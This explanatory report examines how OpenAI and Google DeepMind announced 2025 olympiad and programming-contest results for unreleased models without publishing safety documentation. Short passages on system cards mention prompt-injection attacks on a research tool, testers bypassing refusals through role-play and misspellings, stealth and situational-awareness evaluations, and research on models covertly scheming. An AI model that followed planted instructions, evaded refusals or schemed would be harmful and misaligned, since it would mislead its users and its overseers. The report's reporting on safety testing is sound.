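# AI Models Announced Through Contest Results Without Safety Documentation

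## System cards and why they are tied to a model's release

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model, the safety tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Developers customarily publish one when they release a model. In July and September 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had performed at gold-medal level in international student contests in mathematics and programming. Neither company published a system card with its announcements.

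### Reasoning models and test-time compute

The models were reasoning models, which write out their working, often at length, before giving an answer, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer immediately. OpenAI describes o1 as its first reasoning model, and Google calls such models "thinking models". Developers produce this behaviour through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model during training when its working leads to a good answer.

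Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Two common ways to raise it are to let the model work for longer and to run it many times on the same problem, then choose among the answers, for instance by majority vote. The effect can be large. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares rival models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. In that comparison, xAI's Grok 3 scored 77.3% with one attempt per problem and 93.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports a smaller gain for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It scored 67.4% on a test of real-world questions with one attempt and 72.6% with a vote over 64 attempts.

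A reasoning model's ability varies with how much computing its developer is willing to pay for, so no single number can capture it. This complicates safety testing as well as contest scores, because a test run on a small computing budget can understate what the same model would do on a large one.

### What a card contains and who reads it

The older name is "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole product, including the data and software around a model. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that model cards often discuss the surrounding system, that system cards often discuss the model alone, and that companies use both labels for the reports that come with their latest releases. Google still calls its version a model card.

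OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI rated the model's dangerous capabilities from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. Under the rules at the time, the company could deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. OpenAI tested both the version it launched and a research version without the added safety training, because safety training can hide what a model can do.

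The card also covers safeguards and outside testing. One concern was prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions on a web page hoping the model will follow them. In one group of these attacks, which tried to insert a random location into the final answer, the success rate fell from 18.5% before OpenAI's countermeasures to 2.6% after. Outside testers bypassed some of the model's refusals using role-play and deliberate misspellings, and one tester used deep research to find the communication channels of a group with a record of promoting violence.

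Alignment tests ask whether a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend, or conceal what it is doing. These tests were limited in early 2025. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of five "stealth" challenges and two of eleven on situational awareness (roughly, whether a model can work out and exploit facts about its own circumstances). Alignment testing has since expanded a great deal, and the results can be unwelcome to the developer. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. It also reported that METR, an independent evaluation group, had findings consistent with Anthropic's on how far the model could automate AI research.

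No common standard governs system cards, and they differ widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them and found that more than 90% contained the technical categories of information, while the safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues saw the same weakness in the older transparency reports of social media companies. When nobody outside a company specifies the contents, the company can report what flatters it, and outsiders rarely have enough access to check the rest.

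System cards have several kinds of readers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on interviews, distinguishes researchers, policymakers, businesses that build on a model and the general public, who bring different questions to the same results. Probably few members of the public read a whole card. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, works through one of more than 200 pages for people who won't. Specialists check whether a card's tests support its conclusion. *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes an analyst who had read OpenAI's published biology tests for its o1-preview model and still could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst could make this damaging criticism only because OpenAI had published the tests.

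### From training to release

Deployment, in everyday use, means putting a model to work. External deployment makes it available to people outside the company. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff or systems for real tasks such as writing code or running experiments, as distinct from testing. A model normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer publishes, by custom |
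|---|---|---|
| Training | Evaluators, who test interim versions | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and systems | Nothing |
| Limited outside access | Partners and trusted testers | Varies |
| Release | Customers and the public | The system card, usually the same day |
| After release | Customers and the public | Corrections and additions to the card |

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 illustrates the bottom half of the table. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are both dated 3 September, the day of the release. Selected organisations got access first and paying users got it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). On 9 September OpenAI revised the card, adding among other things a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests.

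A developer may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from 24 February 2026 to the public announcement on 7 April. The paper argues that internal use carries its own dangers. A company's newest model is usually more capable than anything on sale, it may have access to training infrastructure and security controls, and staff sometimes use versions without the safety filters that customers get. Hardly anyone outside the company can see any of this. A contest announcement typically comes during this period, when developers do not customarily publish any safety document.

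Nothing technical stops a developer from writing a system card before a model's release, or for a model it does not intend to sell. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But it still published a full system card covering dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and alignment. The case differs somewhat from the contest models because some outsiders did use Mythos Preview, but it shows that tying system cards to general release is a convention.

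### Where the custom comes from

The convention owes much to promises that companies made to governments. In July 2023, seven developers, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts eight commitments and, after later rounds, fifteen companies. In the sixth commitment, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A model was "within scope" if it was more powerful overall than any model then released.

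An unreleased model could easily meet that condition about power, but it would fail the condition about public release. The drafters knew that such models exist, because the third commitment covers "unreleased model weights", the files that make up a trained model. In 2023, the companies promised to protect those files against theft and insider threats, but they did not promise to report on models they hadn't released.

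On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, they promised to assess their models' risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system", and where appropriate before and during training. They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of this and the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The companies should still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

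These commitments arguably cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. The signatories promised to assess risk well before release and to be transparent about how they do so, and their definition of "frontier AI" is based on capability, with no mention of release. But the transparency clause does not specify a document or a date, or require a separate account of each model. A company that publishes its general policy, and then a card for each model it releases, can reasonably claim to have been transparent about implementation. The companies' practice fits this narrower reading, though the text also permits the broader one.

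The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, company policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Some companies had published theirs early, including OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, December 2023) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024). Much of what system cards now contain comes from these frameworks, because developers use the cards to report whether a model has crossed a threshold.

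Google and OpenAI did not, however, tie their safety testing to release. Google stated in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card that it tests "at a regular cadence and on exceptional capability jumps". It sets alert levels far enough below its actual thresholds that, if a model stays under an alert level, the company can assume no model it develops before the next round of tests will cross the threshold. OpenAI's rule on which models it may develop further also applies long before a model reaches customers. A developer that follows its own framework should therefore have some safety results on its strongest unreleased models, but release determines when the public hears about them.

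### The late cards of early 2025

System cards had already become less closely tied to release before the contests. OpenAI launched deep research without one on 2 February 2025, for subscribers to its Pro plan. *We’re in Deep Research*, a commentary written that month, called this strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretting the lack of "even any brief discussion of red teaming" (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave). In a note added to the launch page on 3 February, OpenAI said it had tested the model, rated it medium risk, and would publish a card "when we widen access to Plus users", a larger group on a cheaper plan. It did both on 25 February, and explained in the card that it had used the interval for further testing.

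Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as long and drew more attention. The company released the model on 25 March as an experimental version and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that documentation was "forthcoming". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still none a week later. Google published a six-page card on 16 April. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", to follow when the 2.5 series became generally available.

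Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The wording of the 2023 commitments gave Google some support, because the companies had promised reports for their releases but had not promised to publish them on release day. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for why the card was late and short on detail. Either Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had adopted a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. Much of the complaint was that nobody outside Google could tell which. By the card's 9 May version, Google was reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed none of its danger thresholds but had set off an early warning for cyberattack capability. People had by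 then been using the model for more than six weeks.

In their explanations, OpenAI and Google both treated the first weeks of public access as less than a full release. Deep research was open only to Pro subscribers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" and then a "preview". If a card is due at release, and the developer decides what counts as release, the developer also decides when the card is due. Sixty British lawmakers raised this issue in an open letter that August, asking Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, as reported by Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5.

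In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. A company could hardly use that argument for a model it was presenting as its best. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 announcement included a strong score on the USA Mathematical Olympiad for Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it responds. Google said in the same post that it was taking extra time over Deep Think's safety evaluations, so it published the score before those evaluations were complete.

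In the summer of 2025, companies still published system cards for ordinary product launches. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, the day ChatGPT agent became available. Two days later, OpenAI announced the International Mathematical Olympiad result of a model it was not releasing, and published no card.

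## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and write out full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. At the July 2025 contest on Australia's Sunshine Coast, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold medals, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Gold required at least 35 points.

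OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each announced that a model had scored 35 points. Publicly available models had done far worse on the same problems. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics contests, tried several of them, picking the best of 32 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

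### The Olympiad results

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July, when its researcher Alexander Wei wrote on X that an "experimental research model" had solved the first five of the six problems. Wei said the model had kept to the students' time limits, used no tools or internet access, and written its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI put the proofs online.

The IMO had no part in marking the proofs. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that OpenAI had hired former IMO medallists from outside the company. Three of them graded each proof, and all three agreed that it was correct. This is weaker than official marking, because OpenAI picked the graders and the IMO does not publish its mark schemes. But anyone could read the proofs, which makes a serious error hard to hide. Wei called the model's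 style "a little atrocious", and the team considered having ChatGPT tidy the text. They posted the originals instead, "for full transparency", as Wei's colleague Noam Brown put it.

OpenAI said less about how its model worked. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute rather than methods designed for the Olympiad. Another researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". Brown compared it with earlier products: "o1 thought for seconds. Deep Research for minutes. This one thinks for hours." In the interview, he said the team had also run a lot of computation in parallel, with several AI agents, but he would not say much about the techniques. None of them said how many copies of the model had run or what it had cost.

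The model failed to solve the sixth problem. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said they "threw a lot of compute" at it, and the model eventually reported that it had no answer. Brown was pleased, because mathematicians had complained that earlier models produced convincing but wrong proofs when they were stuck. A model that reports when it has no answer is easier to rely on, and this was the closest the team came to discussing the model's trustworthiness. But this was only one problem, and a safety evaluator would want to know how often, across many problems, the model gave a convincing but wrong answer instead of reporting that it had none.

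Wei said OpenAI had no plans to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the period as "many months" in a post that appears on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Altman also wrote that the model used "new research techniques we will use in future models". Tworek thought a public release was possible by the end of the year, and Brown wanted to give mathematicians access sooner but had not worked out how.

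Google DeepMind announced its result on Monday 21 July. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had also solved five problems perfectly within the time limit. A year earlier, Google's specialised systems had scored 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language from start to finish.

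Luong and Lockhart gave more detail than OpenAI did about how the model was prepared. Google had trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques that drew on theorem-proving data. It had also given the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on approaching IMO problems to its instructions. While answering, the model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them. Luong and Lockhart, like OpenAI, did not say how much computing was used.

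Google's release plan was also more specific. It planned to give a version of the model first to trusted testers, who are outsiders with early access, and then to subscribers on its AI Ultra plan. Thang Luong told Axios that the contest model differed little from the main Gemini model already available to users. OpenAI, by contrast, presented its model as well ahead of anything it was about to sell, including GPT-5, which it released that August.

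Google's main advantage over OpenAI was official grading. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, had assessed its proofs by the same criteria, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (The Sizzle, 2025) reported a statement in which Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether humans had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. Luong and Lockhart included a similar warning at the end of their post. Official grading therefore established that Google's proofs were correct, but the public still had to rely on Google's and OpenAI's own accounts of how their models had produced their proofs.

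### The dispute over timing

OpenAI made its announcement on the day of the closing ceremony. An IMO grader wrote in a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), that the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and called the AI companies' conduct "disappointing".

Joseph Myers, who was at the closing party, described the organisers' reaction that day in an online forum thread opened three weeks earlier, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025). Myers had spoken to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, who was happy for him to share the general feeling among the jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" for developers to announce results so close to the event. The coordinators wanted companies to wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers stressed that this was not an official statement from the IMO or its board.

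*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that Harmonic, one of the companies that had cooperated with the IMO, posted that the board had asked companies to hold their results until 28 July. Mikhail Samin, who publicised the organisers' complaints on X, wrote that the cooperating companies had agreed to this date at a meeting with IMO representatives on 16 July. After OpenAI announced its result, Google brought its announcement forward by a week, while Harmonic kept to 28 July. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the company had waited at the board's request and had "now been given permission" to publish. The programmer Simon Willison presented this statement alongside Brown's reply for OpenAI.

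Brown said the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to propose a formal version of the contest, in which models write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said the IMO never offered a version that allowed this. Before the announcement, Brown told one organiser about it, and the organiser asked OpenAI to wait until the closing ceremony had ended. Brown said OpenAI did so.

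These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI was not one of the cooperating companies, so it had not agreed to wait until 28 July, and nobody has shown that it knew of the date. The one direct contradiction is a coordinator's claim, relayed by Samin, that OpenAI posted before the ceremony had ended. The grader's blog is consistent with Brown's version, and so is the account of Myers, who said only that the announcement came before the closing party.

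But OpenAI could easily have found out what the organisers wanted. On 28 June, Myers had written in Jiang's thread that any developer wanting independent marking of ordinary-language proofs should have contacted the IMO "some time ago". The coordinators were willing to mark such work, as they did for Google. OpenAI probably didn't break a promise, but it had chosen an arrangement that didn't require it to make one.

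The two sides argued only about courtesy to the students and whether the score was genuine. Neither asked what OpenAI or Google knew about the models' safety.

### AtCoder and the informatics olympiad

OpenAI had entered another contest that same week. At the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, where programmers look for good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly, its model ran unaided for ten hours and came second to a human competitor known as Psyho. OpenAI sponsored the event and did not say which model it had used, as The Decoder reported. (Its system has since won an AtCoder contest outright, solving all five problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.)

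The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, opened in Bolivia just after the IMO ended, and its organisers had noticed the trouble. At a committee meeting, Benjamin Burton described the "immense backlash" against the IMO over AI companies as a cautionary tale. The minutes, published by the IOI (2025), contain the messaging that the committee then drafted for companies taking part:

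- The IOI had to approve any announcement of results, though it would not withhold approval unreasonably.
- Companies had to wait a week after the closing ceremony, until 9 August, and could not mention one another.
- A company competing on site, where staff could watch, was allowed to say that the IOI had verified its conduct.
- A company competing online had to state that nobody had supervised it for human help.
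- The IOI asked every company to report, in as much detail as possible, any human involvement.

No company had signed an agreement when the committee first discussed the matter, so it isn't clear how binding the draft was. The IOI also had a financial interest, since AI companies were paying it sums that its treasurer called substantial. Even so, the draft shows that a contest organiser can ask for disclosure as a condition of publicity. The IOI's requests covered human help and the students' share of press coverage, which matter to a contest. They did not cover safety testing, which a committee of informatics teachers had no obvious reason to raise.

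OpenAI competed online and announced its result in August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), its system came first among the AI entrants and would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants, under the same five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions. The company used several general-purpose models, with simple software to choose among their answers. In 2024, it narrowly missed a bronze medal with a model specially trained for the contest and much more elaborate software.

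Brown said the best model in the group was the one that had won gold at the IMO. OpenAI had evaluated it extensively, found that it was also strong in other areas, including programming, and entered it in the IOI unmodified. By August, OpenAI had tested this model well beyond mathematics and was willing to describe the results in general terms, at least where the model did well.

### The programming finals in September

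The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. At the finals in Baku on 4 September, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only fully correct programs counted, speed affected the ranking, and the top four teams won gold medals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced their results on 17 September. Jonathanirvings, a user of the programming site Codeforces, noted that the two posts appeared five minutes apart.

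OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The judges accepted GPT-5's answers to 11 problems on the first attempt, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth submission. He said OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

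GPT-5 was on sale by then, but the unreleased model contributed to all 12 answers by choosing which solutions to submit. Rohaninejad did not say how many wrong solutions it had discarded. If GPT-5 produced a correct program among many faulty ones, the perfect record on those 11 problems depended a good deal on the unreleased model's selection, and GPT-5 alone might have scored lower.

The models' conditions also differed somewhat from the students'. Commenters on Codeforces quoted the ICPC's description of a special test environment for AI, in which OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", but were unsure what this meant in practice. Ten days after the announcement, Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI told Willison that the models could run and test their code but had no internet access.

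Google's system solved 10 problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems in the first 45 minutes, and its total time would have put it second among the university teams. One of the ten was a problem about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, which no human team solved. Several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran code to test them, and then improved them based on all the agents' attempts. A commenter on Codeforces said the system took 17 submissions to get the ten right.

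Lin and Cheng used the name Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for three versions of the model. The contest entry was "an advanced version". A "similar version" had reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals in Google's internal studies. Subscribers had a "lightweight version", which Google had released in August. Lin and Cheng did not explain how the three differed, and a reader could easily think the medal result was for the version sold to subscribers.

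OpenAI was no more precise about whether one model produced all its summer results. Brown clearly said that the same model competed in the IMO and the IOI. Tworek came closest to an answer for AtCoder, attributing that result, the IMO result and the newly launched ChatGPT agent to the same reinforcement learning system. Tworek added that the agent ran on an earlier version with an older base model. After the ICPC, The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reported that the same models had won the earlier golds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2025), more loosely credited all four results to "a family of general reasoning models". The most likely reading is that one unreleased model, or successive versions of it, competed from July to September.

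### What the companies disclosed

Each company published its model's answers and said something about its training. Both also argued that the results mattered beyond contests. Pachocki described the long-term goal as "automating scientific discovery", and Lin and Cheng wrote that the ICPC demands the same skills as designing new drugs or microchips. These are large claims, and Epoch AI doubted in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the July scores showed much progress. But a company that believes its model's skills carry over to drug design has reason to ask whether they also carry over to biological weapons.

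Neither of Google's posts mentions safety tests. OpenAI came closest to mentioning them in September, when Pachocki wrote that rapid progress "underscores the importance of safety & alignment research" and recommended a study OpenAI had published that day on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. He acknowledged that researchers still needed to understand the alignment of models that reason for a long time. That description fits the contest model well, but he did not say whether anyone had tested it for scheming.

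The table below covers the four IMO and ICPC announcements, together with what the companies' staff added in the following days. "Absent" means the company said nothing publicly about the subject. It may still have run tests, as its safety framework provides, without publishing the results. "Internal uses" refers to internal deployment. Under compute, "partly" means the company gave the time limit and a rough description of the method, but not how much compute it used. OpenAI's July release plan is marked "partly" because OpenAI said only when not to expect the model. Google's September release plan is marked "partly" because it covered the lightweight version and future models but not the contest entry.

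| Announcement | Score | Who graded | Training method | Compute | Tools | Internal uses | Dangerous-capability tests | Alignment tests | Safeguards | Release plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, IMO, 19 July | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Disclosed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Google DeepMind, IMO, 21 July | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Disclosed |
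| OpenAI, ICPC, 17 September | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Disclosed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, ICPC, 17 September | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |

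## What a contest score shows about an unreleased model

When OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, they claimed that the proofs were correct and that their models had written them under exam conditions. They also suggested, OpenAI more strongly than Google, that the result came from a general advance in machine reasoning. The proofs are almost certainly correct. The public mostly has to take the companies' word for the exam conditions. Whether the advance was general matters most for safety, but a contest score is poor evidence on that question.

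### The proofs

*IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025) describes how the organisers set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, fixing how many points the typical kinds of progress are worth. IMO coordinators mark from these schemes, but OpenAI's graders presumably had to work without them. Their absence would matter a good deal for partial solutions, but each model got full marks on five problems and nothing on the sixth. The main risk was a small gap in one of the five proofs, because the cutoff for gold was exactly 35 and losing one point would have meant silver.

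Nobody seems to have found such a gap. Epoch AI reviewed the proofs after the contest and reported no logical holes. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also accepted all five of OpenAI's answers, but judged three of them much worse than Google's. On the geometry problem, Google's model gave the kind of argument the problem's setters probably had in mind, while OpenAI's model turned the figure into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra.

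Memorisation is unlikely to explain the score, because the problems were new. It is a greater concern with older contests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American high-school maths contest, adjusting for how difficult humans found each year. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than expected, probably because those problems had been online long enough to enter the training data.

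The IMO confirmed Google's score, but Luong and Lockhart wrote that its review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". The coordinators would have given the same marks if a different model, or a person, had written the proofs, though nobody has alleged that this happened. Some readers took the certificate to cover more than it did. Davis and Marcus, for example, wrote that Google's model ran under the IMO's supervision, which Google's own post does not claim.

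### The conditions

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, argued in July 2025 that it is a mistake to treat an AI system's ability as a single quantity. He asked readers to imagine the leader of a six-student IMO team changing the rules. The leader might:

- give the students days for each problem, or put them in a machine that speeds up time
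- rewrite the questions in a more convenient form
- allow textbooks, software or the internet
- let all six students work on one problem together
- steer them away from approaches that won't work
- submit only the best of their six solutions
- quietly withdraw the team if none of the solutions is good enough

Although the students would still have written every solution, Tao thought a team that might not consistently reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these altered rules. He said he would not comment on any self-reported result unless the developer had disclosed its method before the contest. Davis and Marcus read this as a snub to OpenAI, though Tao said he had no single result in mind.

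Several of these changes resemble what the companies did. Both had their models make parallel attempts, and Google gave its model general hints and a collection of worked solutions. The limit of four and a half hours also restricts software less than students, since a company with enough hardware can fit far more work into that time. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compared generating many solutions and picking the best to having several students work separately and hand in one set of answers. On quiet withdrawals, AFP (2025) quoted the IMO as saying that companies had "privately tested" closed models on the problems. The public can't know how many companies tried, because those whose models did badly had no reason to tell anyone.

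A model's score could also depend on how the company worded its prompt. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, an online discussion of the marking, one participant pointed out that a few extra words in a prompt can make a problem much easier, and asked whether the companies had posted theirs. The replies linked to the proofs but didn't include any prompts.

MathArena's tests of public models give some idea of how large these effects can be. Each model made 32 attempts at a problem and picked the best by judging its own proofs against one another in a knockout tournament. With this method, GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest, averaged 16 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13. After a brief look at some of the raw proofs, one of the human judges estimated that the models would probably have scored below 10%, or about four points, without this selection. This rough estimate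 suggests that selection alone may have tripled a model's score.

Two other researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, used a multi-step procedure and careful prompting to get Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems as the unreleased models. According to Marcus, they had to include problem-specific hints in two cases, so the result isn't equivalent to an unaided gold medal. But it is very close to what Tao described, since the same public model fell short of bronze when one group tested it and, with some help, fully solved five problems when another did.

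The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models. He argued that nearly any high-school student given most of the advantages on Tao's list would still almost always score zero. He also saw nothing improper in running many copies at once, since AI systems can do that in the real world.

Mowshowitz is mostly right when the goal is to judge danger. Someone using a model to look for software flaws would also run it many times and keep what worked, so the best result under generous conditions is the relevant one. This is why safety testers try to draw out a model's full ability rather than its typical performance. But the conditions still determine who could repeat the result. If a gold medal takes a data centre's worth of computing, only the developer can get that performance for now. If it takes little computing, any customer could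 get it once the company released the model. OpenAI and Google did not disclose how much computing their models used. Mowshowitz also took it as confirmed that the models had no outside tools, but for OpenAI that rested on the company's own statement.

### Whether the advance was general

A medal depends on how hard humans find the problems. Before the contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason, and said the interesting result would be a solution that needed real creativity. The 2025 exam turned out to be a poor test of that. Epoch AI compared it with earlier exams using difficulty ratings for olympiad problems published by Chen, who coaches the American team. The table shows these ratings and the average marks, out of seven for each problem, that Balunovic and colleagues gave two public models.

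| Problem | Difficulty rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | The two gold-medal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

An ordinary IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had five problems rated 25 or below on Chen's scale, which had happened only once before since 2000, and a sixth that the scale classes as "brutal". AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 the year before. The exam therefore had no problems between what AI could already do and what was far out of reach. Harmonic's system, which writes proofs for a computer to check, solved the same five problems.

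Epoch AI concluded that the progress was incremental and mainly in reliability. With one submission per problem, the unreleased models got five long proofs entirely right in a format that no computer could check. Epoch AI thought this mattered beyond mathematics because much useful work is hard to verify automatically.

"Incremental" may understate the result on problem 2, where the best public models scored nothing and both unreleased models got full marks. Before the contest, Epoch AI itself had suspected that language models weren't ready to solve much harder geometry problems by brute algebra, which is how OpenAI's model solved this one. It had given a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and two models solved five. The exam was too lopsided to show whether the models had a new ability.

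OpenAI based its case for a general advance on its methods. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alexander Wei said the team had used general-purpose methods "in the hope that they'll also apply to domains beyond math". His colleague Sheryl Hsu named two: grading outputs that have no single right answer, and working on a hard problem for hours while making steady progress. She said OpenAI was already applying them outside mathematics. But Wei and Hsu also described a group called MathGen making a "mad dash" for the IMO, and Noam Brown said OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data in the preceding months. A general method can still produce a model that is strong mostly in mathematics if the developer trains it on mathematics.

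Marcus saw little reason to assume the systems had wider abilities when neither company would explain why its system worked so much better than earlier ones. Davis and Marcus also thought the odd, muttering style of OpenAI's proofs gave reason to doubt that its model was an ordinary language model with the usual range of uses.

The programming contests that followed are better evidence than the IMO result because they show that the ability extended to code. OpenAI entered the same model in the informatics olympiad without modification, and Lin and Cheng wrote that Google's September result "builds directly on" its IMO medal. But programming contests closely resemble mathematics contests. Both consist of short, precisely stated problems with checkable answers, and neither involves the messy conditions of a laboratory or a real computer network.

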